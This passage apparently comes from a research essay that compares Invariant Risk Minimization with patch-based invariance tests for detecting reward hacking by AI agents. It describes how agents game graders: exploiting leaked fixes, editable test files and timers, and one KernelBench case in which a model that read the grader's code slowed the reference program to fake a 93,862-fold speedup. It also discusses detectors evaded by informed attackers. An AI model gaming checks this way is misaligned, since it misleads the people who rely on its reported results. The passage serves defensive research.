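IRM is limited to the environments the data came from. Photographs from two countries may differ in lighting, animals, cameras and photographers, and an algorithm cannot tell which differences matter. A tester can patch one thing and keep the rest the same, which makes the invariance test a controlled experiment. If the score then drops by more than chance would explain, the patch caused the drop. This conclusion doesn't depend on IRM's assumption that whatever is constant across the training environments stays constant elsewhere.

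The tester can also choose the most informative variants. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem, ten environmental features would require at least eleven environments, but a tester who knows of ten defects can close them all in a single patched environment. If the score drops, reopening the defects one at a time shows which ones the agent can use without the others.

Developers can also test a grader before using it to test an agent. *Gaia2* took correct sequences of actions, changed them in ways known to keep or destroy their correctness, and checked whether the grader accepted and rejected the right ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing graders this way before training any agent on them. IRM has no comparable check, since nobody knows in advance which features of a photograph a network should treat as invariant.

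### Knowing the defect

Much of IRM's difficulty comes from discovering environmental features among everything a network could compute from an image. A tester often already knows the defect. Leaked fixes, editable tests and unprotected timers recur across programming tasks, so developers can look for and remove them. *Maco-RL* describes removing leftover copies and history that reveals the fix, and restoring protected test files before grading. When defects are planted, the tester also knows exactly which action counts as an exploit.

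Access to the grader's code makes it easier to find new defects. KernelBench calculates a program's speedup by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the agent's program. In one task, an attacking model that could read the grader's code slowed down the reference program and achieved an apparent speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers with access to the code used this exploit twice, but attackers without access never found it in 49 attempts.

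Knowledge of the grader also makes patches more general. Fixing the underlying defect stops stronger attackers too, unless they can exploit another one. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote Zhong and colleagues' patches, was weaker than the models used to test them, but the patches still reduced the success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal Bench.

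This advantage disappears when nobody suspects the defect. IRM was meant for such cases, but a defect that nobody has thought to vary may be the same in every environment, in which case IRM cannot detect it either.

### Judging one agent

A loophole in IRM's constraint can do serious damage because IRM searches for the lowest training error, which favors any misleading predictor the constraint fails to exclude. An invariance test only examines an existing agent, so if the agent's training never involved the test, an agent that should fail would pass only by coincidence.

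The tester also doesn't have to tune a penalty weight, calculate a gradient or learn a representation that works in every environment. The agent can be a network, a conventional program or a combination of the two. A test can be useful even if it covers only one task and one exploit, whereas IRM is meant to produce a model that works in all environments.

The advantage weakens when developers use the test results to train or select agents. Training and selection then favor agents that exploit defects in ways the test misses, much as IRM favors predictors that satisfy its constraint for the wrong reasons. The precision of Akter and colleagues' detector fell to 65.9% when they tested it against evasion attempts by someone who knew how it worked. Keeping some patched environments out of training and model selection preserves part of the advantage.

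### Failing and surviving a clean patch

If a patch removes only the defect from an environment and an agent's score then falls by more than chance would explain, the original score depended on the defect, regardless of how the agent behaves in other environments. The drop does not show that the agent intended to exploit the defect, and it may be a false alarm if the patch also removed something legitimate.

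If an agent's score holds up after the change, the test shows much less than if the score had dropped. The score did not depend noticeably on that defect in those tasks, but the agent may have switched to honest work or to another exploit, or it may use the defect under different instructions.

In Akter and colleagues' data, about 17% of the answers were cases of gaming, and their system raised a false alarm for 6.2% of the others. Their format test caught 76.4% of exploits that depended on format and about 15% of those that did not. If the format test had the same false-alarm rate and all the gaming depended on format, an alarm would raise the probability of gaming from 17% to about 72%, and passing the test would lower it to about 5%. If none of the gaming depended on format, passing would lower it only to about 16%. An alarm from a test with no false alarms would raise the probability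 to 100%.
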